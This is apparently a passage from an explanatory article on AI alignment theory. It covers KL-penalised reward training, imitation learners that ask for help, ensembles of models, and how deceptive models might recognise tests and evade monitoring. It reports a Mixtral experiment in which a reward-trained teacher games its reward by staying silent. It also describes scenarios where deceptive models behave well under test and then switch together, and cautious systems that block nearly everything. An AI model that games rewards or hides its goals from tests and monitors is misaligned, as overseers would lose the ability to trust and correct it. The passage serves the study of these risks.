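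The checking system would also have to be honest. According to the proposal, a suitable prior favours honest theories over ones with hidden agendas, and more computing power brings the system closer to a single correct solution. Critics in online debates reply that a Bayesian network could also give cautious answers throughout training and later confidently call a harmful action safe. Supporters respond that a model of the world need not be an agent. The critics doubt that the two would stay separate, because reasoning well about the world may require pursuing goals, such as deciding what to investigate next.

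### Why an average is easy to exploit

The backup example assumed that a deceptive model already had most of the posterior. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an average can be dangerous even when such models are rare. The paper studies a common way to train language models, in which a model learns to earn reward but is penalized for departing from a base model that imitates people. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models.

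Their theorem concerns an ideal base model that averages over all computable imitators and gives shorter programs more prior probability. For any program that imitates people, another program does the same until some unprecedented event and then maximises reward. If the second program is 20 bits longer, its prior probability is about a millionth of the first one's. The two predict the same actions until the event occurs, so data from before the event can't change that ratio.

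The average must therefore give the reward-maximising behaviour a probability of at least about one in a million after the event. A model trained for reward can switch to that behaviour completely for a one-time penalty of about 20 bits, even if no person in the training data would act that way. More data help only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened, and this is extremely slow.

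The researchers tested part of this argument on Mixtral, a language model. They trained a version of it to play a teacher, rewarding it for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. With a total divergence limit of 20 nats (about 29 bits) per conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, because the student's empty replies counted as neutral and reliably earned half the maximum reward. It incurred most of the penalty early, and staying silent after that added little. Another language model preferred the original model's conversations 89% of the time. The experiment shows how training for reward can amplify a behaviour to which the base model assigned very low probability, though it did not involve deception.

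Replacing the average with the minimum over the top set solves the problem in theory. If the true demonstrator is in the set, the minimum never exceeds the demonstrator's probability for any action, so the penalty for departing from the minimum is at least as large as the penalty for departing from the demonstrator. When the minimum rules out every action, the system must ask for help.

No one has a practical way to compute this minimum for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues say an ensemble may be a step in the right direction. But where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse an ensemble without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant peaks of the posterior.

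### Would the set contain an honest model?

Much of the online debate is about whether real systems would contain the honest model that these results require. Critics argue that a posterior over neural networks would include models with the same spurious goals as those in an ordinary ensemble, since both favour the functions that random networks represent easily. They also argue that if a different prior would be better, developers could adjust ordinary training to match it.

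Supporters answer that the main problem is keeping track of every plausible alternative, which ordinary networks do badly. They also suggest that a Bayesian method could cover the posterior with fewer resources than a huge ensemble, or make guarantees easier to prove. Nobody has yet demonstrated these advantages at scale. The critics have some evidence, because ordinary training and posterior sampling favoured similar functions in the small networks discussed earlier. Better sampling would find an honest model that an ensemble had missed, but it would not make honest models more probable.

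Another objection is that an ensemble of N networks cannot resolve probabilities much below 1/N. The guarantees may depend on models with far smaller probabilities, and a small ensemble would almost certainly miss these models, just as it would miss a rare coin-seeker.

Critics reply that acting on such rare models might do more harm than good. One possible theory is "predict harm whenever a person would not understand what is going on". Its posterior share may not be especially small, so a system that acted on every rare theory would block nearly everything beyond human understanding. Supporters would set the threshold according to the stakes, so that rare theories affect dangerous decisions but not routine ones. The explosion game supports the critics' worry because its most cautious settings blocked almost everything.

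*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (Cohen, 2021), a forum post that introduced the imitation learner, led to a debate about many deceptive models acting together. In one commenter's scenario, they all imitate the demonstrator perfectly until the true model drops out of the top set, then all change their behavior at the same moment, with no model left in the set to disagree.

The reply was that this would not happen if α were low enough. Deceptive models that match the true model's predictions gain no weight relative to it, so they cannot displace it over time. The theorem already limits the chance that the true model drops out through bad luck. This is a good answer for the ideal learner, but it does not cover an ensemble of five or ten networks, which may have no honest member from the start. Its members could then agree even as they caused harm.

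The commenters also disagreed about how many questions the learner would have to ask. If each deceptive model changes course at a different time, each may need its own question. One commenter sketched a method for the simplest case, in which every model makes definite predictions. Let ε be the total prior probability of the deceptive models, and δ the least that the true model could have. The number of questions is then roughly

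log(1/ε) + ε/δ

With ε at 1% and δ at 0.001%, this is about 1,000 questions, which might be acceptable. But if the deceptive models were 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable as the true one, it would be about 10³⁰ questions. Under a prior that favours short programs, a deceptive program only 100 bits shorter than the honest one would produce that ratio.

One side expected the honest program to be shorter, because a deceptive model must work out the honest answer and also decide when to depart from it. The other side replied that a program can be shorter than something it computes, so a short deceptive program might generate a long description of a person. The debate did not settle which program would be shorter. The programs in the reward-maximising proof are longer than the honest ones they copy, but other kinds of deceptive program could still be shorter.

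Running all these models would also take a lot of computation. Ordinary training searches for one good network, while the learner has to consult its whole top set at every step. If the number of models grew in proportion to ε/δ, the example above would require about 1,000 times the computation of a single model, before anyone asked a question.

### When models recognise tests

Agreement on test inputs should reassure an overseer less if a deceptive model would often recognise a test. Such a model might also suspect that real work is a test, and then it would often behave well there too.

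Suppose an overseer has 1,000 test situations, of which 10 would distinguish an honest model from one that openly pursued a different goal. If a deceptive model acts on its goal only when it does not identify a situation as a possible test, and it misses a random 4% of tests, then on average 0.4 of those 10 situations would reveal it. The chance that at least one would is about one in three. The real chance could be lower, because situations that offer a clear opportunity for harm may also look the most like tests.

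An ensemble could improve these odds if its members recognised different tests. Deceptive members with the same goal would then behave differently whenever only some of them suspected a test. With five members that each miss 4% of tests independently, at least one would act on its goal in 18% of the distinguishing situations. However, copies of one pretrained model probably share much of what they know about tests, just as reward models with the same pretraining shared errors, so they would tend to miss the same tests.

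Agreement on test inputs is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't hiding its goal, and more tests of the same kind may barely strengthen it. Disagreement is still informative because it shows that some of the models behave differently from the others. An overseer should treat it as a reason to investigate, even if it appears in only one test and disappears when someone repeats that test in a way that makes it more obvious that it is a test.

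Comparing models on real decisions avoids part of this problem. The imitation learner compares what its models would do when it has to act, so a deceptive model cannot carry out its plan without first disagreeing with the honest one. The system must compare the proposals before acting and be able to wait for an answer.

Developers already do something similar when they use one AI system to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes this monitoring as a core approach because developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. A live comparison of several models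 would not depend on reading an agent's reasoning, but it would fail if all the models came from one pretrained network and had acquired the same hidden goal.
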